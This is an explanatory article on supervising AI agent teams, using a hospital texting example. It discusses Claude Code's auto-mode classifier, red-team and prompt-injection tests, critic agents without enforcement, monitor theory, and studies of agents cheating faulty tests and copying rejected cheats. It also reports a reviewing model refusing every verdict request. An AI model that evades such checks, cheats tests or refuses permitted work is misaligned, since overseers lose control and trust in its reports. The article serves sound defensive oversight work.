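Removing tool results also removes facts the classifier needs. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the ID from a list of the user's own jobs or made it up. Anthropic has since used ordinary code to supply some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and reports the answer to the classifier. It also reports whether the destination of an upload is public or private. Developers can add their own facts about a tool's result. Supplying selected facts is safer than showing the classifier the whole result,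 provided an attacker can't write those facts.

A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them. If it finds something that looks like planted instructions, it adds a warning and passes the text to the agent. This protects the agent only if it heeds the warning, so the classifier serves as a backup.

### Deciding whether the user agreed

Anthropic's current rules for the classifier put hard denials first, and nothing the user says can lift them. One such denial covers sending secrets or private code outside the organization. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push. An exception in the settings can lift a soft denial, and so can a user who specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but a general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't.

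The rules are written in plain English and interpreted by a model, so they are less reliable than rules enforced by code. A developer's personal exception can override an organization's soft denial. A limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", blocks matching actions only while the message remains in the history, and Claude Code may remove that message when it shortens the history during a long run. For any limit that must hold, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

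The user's messages therefore carry great authority, and anything that can write to them gains that authority. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses that limit what agents may do, tested auto mode by instructing an agent to make particular calls. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system message, but allowed every call when the same instruction was in the user's message. Trusting the user's message in this way is reasonable when a person typed it, but in a team of agents the "user" is often another program.

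### Work passed to another agent

When Claude delegates a task, its instruction to the subagent appears where a user's message normally would. A classifier that monitored only the subagent would therefore treat everything in the instruction as authorized by the user. To prevent this, auto mode checks at three points.

- Before the subagent starts, the classifier compares the task with what the person asked for, and can refuse the delegation.
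- While the subagent works, its actions go through the same tiers and rules as Claude's own.
- When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, in case hostile text took control of it along the way. If something looks wrong, Claude still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

The final review can't undo anything, and it is also more lenient than the check on each action when the classifier fails. If the classifier gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a note that Claude should verify the work. A developer with stricter needs could hold the report until the review succeeds.

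Claude Code also reviews messages that Claude sends to other agents, though its default rules allow messages between agents working together in one session. In the hospital, the equivalent of the delegation check would happen when the planner tells the administrator whom to text. The classifier would need the staff member's original request at that point, because the planner's instruction to text 400 patients would look like a clear and specific order on its own.

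### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, the run continues. Claude gets the reason, often just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Ending the run at the first block would be impractical even if false blocks were rare. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a run with 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false block.

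An agent that is allowed to continue can also try again. Suppose the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each harmful attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts got through would be 1 − 0.83ⁿ, which is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. The chance would rise more slowly in practice because real attempts resemble one another, but a limit on refusals clearly matters.

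Auto mode has such a limit, at 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an interactive session, it then pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person. In the March design, an unattended run ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code instead refuses the action and Claude keeps working. An operator who wants the run to stop has to arrange that, for example with a hook (the operator's own code) that Claude Code calls after each denial to keep count.

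Since version 2.1.302, an unattended run with no mode specified starts in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or the operator's own code approves it. An overnight job that worked under an older version may therefore do very little after an update, though this is safer than letting it make unapproved calls.

### The same dangerous command, shown to people

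Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic studied how much protection the prompts gave.

Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each tester's session in a purpose-built environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

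The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, called approval fatigue, explains only part of the gap between the testers and the classifier, because even fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so adding a person who clicks through prompts would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

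The result does not support a general comparison of people and models. The testers had no stake in the files they were working on, and a developer might look harder at a command that threatens their own project. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product, designed the study and defined what counted as clearly dangerous. It also reported no false-block rate for the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The difference is so large that these limitations are unlikely to reverse it for reviewers who click out of habit, but they leave open how the classifier would compare with an expert who had time to think.

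Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole job, but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections will concern taste or technique, so the 39% overstates how often users catch something dangerous, but it does suggest that they read the plans. This helps with an unattended run because a person can review the plan before leaving. At 6 p.m., the hospital's staff member could spend five minutes checking the list of recipients and the wording, which is probably more useful than answering 400 separate prompts.

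Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

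These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how often each mode led to a flag. If auto mode sessions were flagged three times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall, since three times 2.4 is 7.2. People may also choose auto mode for different kinds of work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

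### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the surrounding system. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic had not seen these attacks, the result is good evidence that the changes help with more than the examples used to make them. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the classifier misses attacks in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

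Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It wrote 72 scenarios with hostile text designed to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal passwords, and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, though this doesn't rule out a small success rate. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

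This test measured mostly the Claude models' own resistance rather than the protection auto mode adds. With all of auto mode's checks switched off, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two attempts in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The attacks were also tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them to the current one.

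Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison describes an attack that would be hard for any such classifier to catch. A software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks like routine preparation, and the classifier never examines the code that steals the data. Willison prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

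### Requests that leave their limits unstated

The highest miss rates come from a test with no attackers. AmPermBench, built by Ji and colleagues, consists of 128 requests for routine work on computer systems: canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and code branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves the limits on the agent's actions unclear. An answer key lists what the agent was allowed to change.

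Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed, counting file edits that skipped the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues consider this compatible with Anthropic's 17% miss rate because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The products' checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

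In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files from a range of experiments. The agent proposes deleting files that belong to a colleague, and the checker approves. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer with the same information might well have approved those 132 too.

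That partly justifies the checkers' decisions. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a vague request should lead to a block, but in about half the cases it didn't.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files owned by alex, in the development area, belonging to one named component. They resubmitted the same recorded actions to the same checkers.

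| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of classifier error, whereas changes to a classifier usually reduce one and increase the other. It helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents did the complete tasks again with the limits stated, none of the 384 runs included a forbidden action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be. The forbidden actions also all came from one benchmark.

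A stronger model was not an adequate substitute for the human reviewer. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge Claude Code's actions, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused all 197 requests for the slower verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134, so the miss rate alone would have been misleading.

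The study also bears on Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the checker. Once the limits were explicit, a checker often needed those results to apply them. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in a list that a tool returned earlier. When the same test was run on nine models with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Trusted code could instead look up the owner and tell the checker, without exposing it to everything a tool returns.

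In one run with the limits stated, Codex rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but approved 16 of them anyway, generally because the damage would be small or reversible. A checker for an unattended run should reject any action that lacks authorization, however small or reversible the damage.

A checker's verdicts can also vary when nothing has changed. Claude Code's default checker judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A measured miss rate averages over this variation, so an action that the checker blocked in a test may get through in real use.

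### Where a person still has to be involved

Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes changes to live systems, and states in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety". In organizations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, interactive sessions start in Manual mode by default, but auto mode remains available.

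Some of Anthropic's customers don't let auto mode approve certain actions, such as contacting other people. Anthropic reports that Evan Magnussen, the platform engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. The hospital's texting function is the kind of contact he excluded. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking every call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure.

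Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by overriding or stopping them. Organizations that use these systems must provide competent human oversight (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 set fixed delays for the high-risk rules, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and both oversight duties are in those sections. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They begin in 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian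 regulator.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include triage of emergency patients. A system that only sends appointment reminders probably falls outside the list, but one that decides which patients to treat first could fall within it. Under the Act, most high-risk systems don't need a person to approve each action, but their overseers should be aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A person who approves nearly everything by habit would therefore be poor evidence of effective oversight. A classifier can support the person responsible, but a hospital with a high-risk system would still need someone able to understand what the system was doing and stop it. Running the system overnight with nobody on call would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

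### A classifier for the hospital's texts

Suppose the hospital wants its agents to answer patients' replies overnight, which means the wording can't come from a template. Ordinary code would still check the recipient, the phone number and the count. A classifier would judge only what the code can't, mainly whether the text fits the job and whether it gives away anything private. The following details are illustrations.

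Before leaving, the staff member writes down the limits of the job:

```
Answer replies from patients who received a reminder today.
Discuss only the time and place of the appointment.
Do not mention a diagnosis, a test result or a medicine.
Do not change or cancel an appointment.
If a patient describes symptoms, do not answer; alert the on-call nurse.
```

The agents get these limits too, since clear limits improved the agents' behavior even more than the checkers' verdicts did. The classifier receives the limits, the exact text message and the appointment record, which code fetches from the database. It doesn't receive the planner's messages or the administrator's reasons for sending the text. Whether to include the patient's reply is harder to decide, because the classifier may need it to judge the answer, but a stranger could have written it to deceive the classifier. A separate model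 with no tools could pick a category for the reply from a fixed list, such as "asks about the time", and code could pass only that category to the classifier.

In AG2, the developer can mark the texting function as needing approval and have the `hitl_hook` call the classifier instead of a person. The hook should return "y" only for a clear verdict to allow, and "n" for a block, a refusal to judge or an unreadable answer. It should never return "always", and it should end the run after three refusals.

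The developer can test the classifier by changing the limits while keeping the message the same. "Your appointment is at 9; please bring your insulin" should fail under the limits above, because it mentions a medicine. It should pass if the staff member has explicitly allowed that sentence. If the verdict is the same both times, it depends on how risky the message looks rather than on what the staff member authorized. The developer needs to run each pair of tests several times, since one correct verdict may be luck.

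## Using other agents as reviewers

Claude Code's classifier judges actions from outside the conversation. A developer can also add an agent inside the conversation that reviews what the other agents propose and approves or objects. Developers usually call this agent a critic or a safeguard. In AutoGen, adding one takes little more than writing its system message. Whether it can replace a human reviewer depends largely on what the surrounding code does when it objects.

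### The Safeguard in AutoGen's coding application

Wu and colleagues built one of AutoGen's first applications around a reviewer. The application answers questions about a supply chain, such as how costs would change if one supplier stopped shipping to one coffee roastery. An agent called the Commander passes each question to the Writer, which writes code to calculate the answer. The Commander then sends the code to the reviewer, called the Safeguard, and runs it only if the Safeguard clears it. Otherwise the Writer has to try again.

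On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the separate Safeguard identified unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety. Its F1 score was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5-turbo. That score combines precision and recall into one number, so it doesn't show how many unsafe programs got through. Both models are long out of date, but the result is early evidence that separating the two jobs helps, particularly when the model is weak.

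AG2 still publishes a version of this application, and its approval step can easily go wrong. The Safeguard is instructed to answer "SAFE" or "DANGER", and the program runs the code unless the answer contains "DANGER" in capitals. An empty answer, a refusal to judge, or the sentence "This is not safe" would all let the code run. If the program instead required the answer to be exactly "SAFE", any other answer would block the code.

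The printed example also has a scoping error. The Safeguard reads the Writer's new code, but the function that runs the program uses a variable that still holds the original sample program. The error is harmless here, but with a function that sends texts, the reviewer could approve one message and the program could send another.

### Detecting a problem and acting on it

In the supply-chain application, ordinary code acts on the Safeguard's verdict, but no such code acts on a critic's verdict in an AutoGen group chat. Yuhang Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, inspected version 0.2.38 of AutoGen and found three things that can stop an agent: the stopping test, the reply cap and the human-input mode. None of them responds to a safety verdict. The critic's objection enters the history as another message, which the next agent may follow or ignore. If a critic in the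 hospital wrote "do not text this patient's sister", the administrator could still call the texting function on its next turn.

Wang therefore separates two probabilities that most tests combine. The detection probability, p_d, is the chance that the reviewer flags an attack. The enforcement probability, p_e, is the chance that the program stops after the reviewer flags an attack. If the reviewer flags 90% of attacks but the program never stops, the team is no safer than one without a reviewer.

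Wang gave agents 50 tasks, such as handling email and managing files, and tampered with their plans. Each agent's model then reviewed the plan and could raise a safety flag. In one condition the program recorded the flag and carried on, and in the other it ended the run. In a pooled set that included open-weight models, stopping on a flag cut the share of successful attacks from 48.3% to 10.8%. On five closed models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, the share fell from 26–58% to 0–2%. The reviewer was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from acting on its flags.

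The program wrongly stopped only 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%), each time because the plan contained cautious wording, such as a step to verify the user's permission. However, the attackers had an unusual advantage because they could write directly into the agent's plan. When hostile text arrived only through tool results, just 1.8% of attacks succeeded even without the stop, so the benefit for most teams should be smaller than the headline figures.

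Wang also reports a fall from 74% to 24% for AutoGen, but these figures come from a separate program that imitates AutoGen's planner-critic loop, not from AutoGen itself. The code inspection is direct evidence that AutoGen 0.2.38 has no built-in stop.

A developer can add the missing stop by writing a custom `is_termination_msg` that checks the critic's verdict. In a group chat, this test belongs on the manager, which receives every message. The developer also has to set a fixed speaking order in which the critic always comes before the agent that runs the tools. If the manager's model chooses the speakers, it may pick that agent first, and the critic's objection will arrive after the text message has been sent.

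### Correcting the formula

Wang puts the argument into a formula, which gives a lower bound on the share of attacks that succeed:

attack success ≥ 1 − p_d × p_e

Every attack should succeed with no enforcement (p_e = 0). With full enforcement (p_e = 1), at least 29% should still succeed, because Wang measured p_d at about 0.71. In the test, 10.8% succeeded. Wang counts this as confirming the prediction, but it contradicts the prediction because it is below the predicted minimum.

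The proof assumes that every attack succeeds unless the program stops it, but in the experiment only 48.3% succeeded when the program did not stop them. Wang attributes this to agents occasionally halting on their own, which makes p_e slightly larger than 0. If p_d is 0.71, however, p_e would have to be about 0.73 to bring attack success down to 48.3%.

A better formula includes a base rate, b, for the share of attacks that succeed when nothing stops them:

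attack success = b × (1 − p_d × p_e)

With b at 0.483 and full enforcement, the corrected prediction is 0.483 × 0.29, or about 14%. This is within the 95% confidence interval for the measured 10.8%, which runs from 7% to 15%.

It assumes that the reviewer is as likely to flag an attack that would have succeeded as one that would have failed anyway. The measured fall would mean that the reviewer caught about 78% of the attacks that would have succeeded, somewhat more than 71%. A single average also hides large differences between models. Wang traces the remaining successes in the pooled set to open-weight models whose reviews never triggered a stop, while the closed models stopped nearly everything. A developer should therefore measure p_d for the model that will do the reviewing.

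Wang's main point still holds after the correction. If p_e is 0, attack success stays at b no matter how good the reviewer is, and a better reviewer only makes the log more accurate.

### Tools that do stop on a flag

Wang found no built-in enforcement in any of five agent designs and frameworks, but is wrong to say that no deployed framework has it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a developer can attach a check called a guardrail, which can itself be an agent. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the guardrail sets a value called a tripwire, which ends the run with an error when triggered. AG2's policy safeguards can also block a message, and Claude Code's classifier can block an action.

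A guardrail can still stop a run too late or check the wrong step. According to OpenAI's guide to the toolkit's JavaScript version, input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, so the agent may already have used a tool when the tripwire triggers. Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the check. Input guardrails also check only the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only the last, so in the hospital neither would examine a text message that the administrator sent halfway through the run. OpenAI recommends putting the check on the tool that has the side effect. These tool guardrails run at every call, but they don't cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands.

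When one of AG2's older guardrails detects a problem, it transfers control to an agent the developer has chosen, such as a compliance agent. This interrupts the original agent, but what happens next depends on the agent that takes over.

In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a separate reviewer agent can answer approval requests instead of a person. If it denies an action, the main agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer sees only actions for which Codex would have asked permission. Setting the approval policy to "never" stops these requests, so an operator who chose it because nobody would be available overnight would also have switched off the reviewer.

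All of these designs need a rule for missing or unreadable verdicts. On the AgentDojo tests, 47.3% of attacks on the model Grok-4 still succeeded even though a flag would stop the run, because Wang's program found no readable flag in 87% of the runs. By default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library also fails open, meaning it lets the run continue if a guardrail breaks, for example because the developer misspelled the model's name, although its documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode. A stricter setting raises an error instead.

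Rejecting a plan when the reviewer's verdict is unreadable keeps unapproved plans from going ahead, but much of the night's work will stop if the reviewer is often unclear about harmless plans too. It is better to choose a reviewer that keeps to a fixed format.

### Bad examples in the shared history

Agents in a group chat see what a reviewer accepts and rejects, and they learn from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

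Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An ordinary program marked code in this record as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated too. The reviewer would probably have rejected most of these copied cheats as well, but each one is another chance for it to make a mistake. In the hospital, a rejected attempt to text a patient's relative could give another agent the same idea, along with the relative's number. Keeping rejected proposals out of the shared history therefore seems sensible, though Vaid has not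 tested whether this stops cheating from spreading.

Wrong approvals do more damage. When the record marked a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, and adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance only reduced this to 68%. After a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it had. A critic therefore loses most of its influence if it comments only after the system has accepted an action.

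Cheating could carry over to the next job. When agents got a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had read an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared, with rates of 39% and 32%. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each patient.

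The results vary greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied far more often than one of OpenAI's, so a developer can't infer from the company's name that a model will resist copying. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments show that bad examples can spread among agents, but not how often a first one appears in ordinary use.

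### Responsibility for the whole job

A reviewer may check only its own part of the work, even when its approval is required. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety goal and the cost goal.

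Teams tended to catch fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for two versions of Claude Opus, and 5 or less for two other models. Better models did not consistently have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each part of the program before the team could mark it finished. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these measures reliably closed the gap.

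Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a task for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the fault when they noticed it. Each agent kept to its own part, which is usually what its instructions require.

Two changes helped. One was to name a coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to edit any file. The other was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team, and how much of that gain the researchers could explain by agents testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

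| Arrangement | Gain, in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 62% |

The specification hardly changed whether agents tested the whole program. It seems to have made each agent more cautious about its own part, which would explain why the specification works well alongside a safety lead.

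The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. A language model that already knew how each run had turned out identified the agents' behavior from transcripts. On the news task, the same behavior explained the gap consistently for only one model. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, but it only partly closed the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, and the higher safety scores came with lower savings.

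The hospital's team could fail in the same way. The analyst might check that the records are correct and the administrator might check that the wording is polite, while no agent checks that these are the patients the staff member meant. The developer should assign that last check to one named agent, and write down what a safe run looks like before the planner divides up the work.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

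Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to if both miss the same problems. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they have exactly the same blind spot, both miss the full 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer and ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between models judging the same claims. At that value, two reviewers with a 10% miss rate would both miss about 3.3% of harmful messages, more than three times the figure for independent reviewers.

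Most teams of agents run on a single model, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), so their reviewers are likely to share weaknesses with the agents they review. The paper found a 52.2% overlap between the problems identified in separate reviews by one model, so a second review by the same model can still find new ones. Using different models does not ensure independent reviews. The paper cites earlier work in which two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also found that mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot.

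Wang found that review by another company's model was worse than self-review, with 10.3% of attacks succeeding instead of 4.5%. Wang blames similar safety training, but shared blind spots could at most make another model as bad as the original, not worse. The failures all came from one pairing, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's plans and 33.3% of attacks succeeded. Opus also did poorly at reviewing its own plans, so a simpler explanation is that it was a weak reviewer on this test. Skill at planning is also a poor guide to skill at reviewing. Among ten open-weight models, the one Wang considered the strongest planner missed nearly every harmful step.

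Reviewers can also agree that nothing is wrong when they have all missed the same problems. *Catching One in Five (2026)* compared a model's judgments with a full human review of conversations from a restaurant-ordering agent. In one batch, the model found 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people identified. In another, it found no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

A reviewing model is therefore best paired with a check that fails for different reasons. Ordinary code that compares a phone number with the hospital's database doesn't share the reviewer's training, and persuasive wording can't change its result.

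### Giving a reviewer binding power

A reviewer has binding power if the action cannot happen without its approval. The simplest way to do this is to put the reviewer behind the tool instead of in the group chat. The following procedure illustrates this for the hospital.

```
when outreach_admin requests a text message:
    save the exact recipient and wording under a new ID
    give the reviewer the staff member's request,
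        the limits of the job and the saved message
    if the answer is exactly "ALLOW" and that ID:
        send the saved message
    otherwise:
        refuse, and add 1 to the refusal count
    if the refusal count reaches 3:
        end the run
```

Saving the message before the review ensures that the program sends what the reviewer read. The ID prevents an old approval from authorizing a new message. As with the classifier, the program refuses unless the approval is clear. The texting function must accept requests only through this procedure, or another agent could call it directly.

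The reviewer should receive only what it needs to judge the message, as OpenAI also advises, not the whole group chat. If the procedure refuses the message, the other agents should learn only that it was refused and whether they may try again. The full proposal and the reviewer's reasons can go into a log that no agent reads.

Before the first message goes out, the reviewer should compare the complete list of patients with the staff member's request. Checking messages one at a time would repeat the mistake of the nine-agent teams, because each message may look fine even if the list contains the wrong patients. The reviewer can also be allowed to correct drafts, as the safety lead was, provided every corrected message goes through the same procedure. It should have no tool for sending messages, because nothing would check the ones it sent.

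Some cases will remain unclear, such as the request to contact a "patient" when the records list two. For these, the reviewer could have a third answer, "HOLD", which saves the message for the staff member to decide on in the morning.

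## Stating what is guaranteed

If the texting function sends a message only after a reviewer has approved that exact message, no unapproved text can go out, whatever the agents write to one another. This is a guarantee because it holds for every possible run, given some assumptions about the software around the agents. The reviewer may still approve bad messages, and someone has to measure the rate at which this happens on a sample of runs. The hospital should know which of its requirements it can guarantee before it leaves its agents alone overnight. Most of the theory for working this out is older than language models.

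### Runs and policies

A run is a sequence of events, such as messages, tool calls and tool results, in the order in which they happen:

σ = e₁, e₂, e₃, …

Some runs end, and others would continue forever if nothing stopped them. A policy is a set of allowed runs, and a run complies if it belongs to the set.

Policies have to cover whole runs because an event can be harmless on its own and still complete a violation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the written description of the cargo, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but together they misuse the medical marking. Similarly, in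 the hospital, a second reminder to a patient is wrong only because one was already sent.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of policy. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates the property, it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterward can repair the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning e₁, …, eᵢ with no continuation in P. "No appointment gets two reminders" is a safety property because once a second reminder is sent, no later event can undo it.

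A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation in P, so a run can still comply however badly it has gone so far. "Every patient on the list eventually gets a reminder" is a liveness property. If no reminders have gone out by 3 a.m., the property has not been violated, because the agents might still send them.

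Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "every appointment gets exactly one reminder" combines the safety property "no appointment gets more than one" with the liveness property "every appointment eventually gets at least one". Splitting a requirement this way is useful because a monitor can enforce the safety part but not the liveness part.

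### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor observes only the current run. The policy must therefore judge each run by itself, without comparing it with others.
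2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the events so far violate the policy, it cannot let the run continue in the hope that later events will fix the problem, because the run might end first. It has to reject that beginning and everything that could follow it.
3. The monitor can stop a run only after a finite number of events. Every forbidden run must therefore have a finite beginning that the monitor rejects.

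It follows that every forbidden run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it cannot make the seller provide the service, because the seller can choose to do nothing. Likewise, the hospital's monitor can stop the administrator from texting the wrong person but cannot make it text the right one. Many policy wrappers refuse a call and let the agent try something else, but this does not enlarge the set of policies that can be enforced.

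### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers a monitor that can also edit the sequence of events. It can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and insert the action once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases use the same idea when they make a group of changes visible only after the group is complete.

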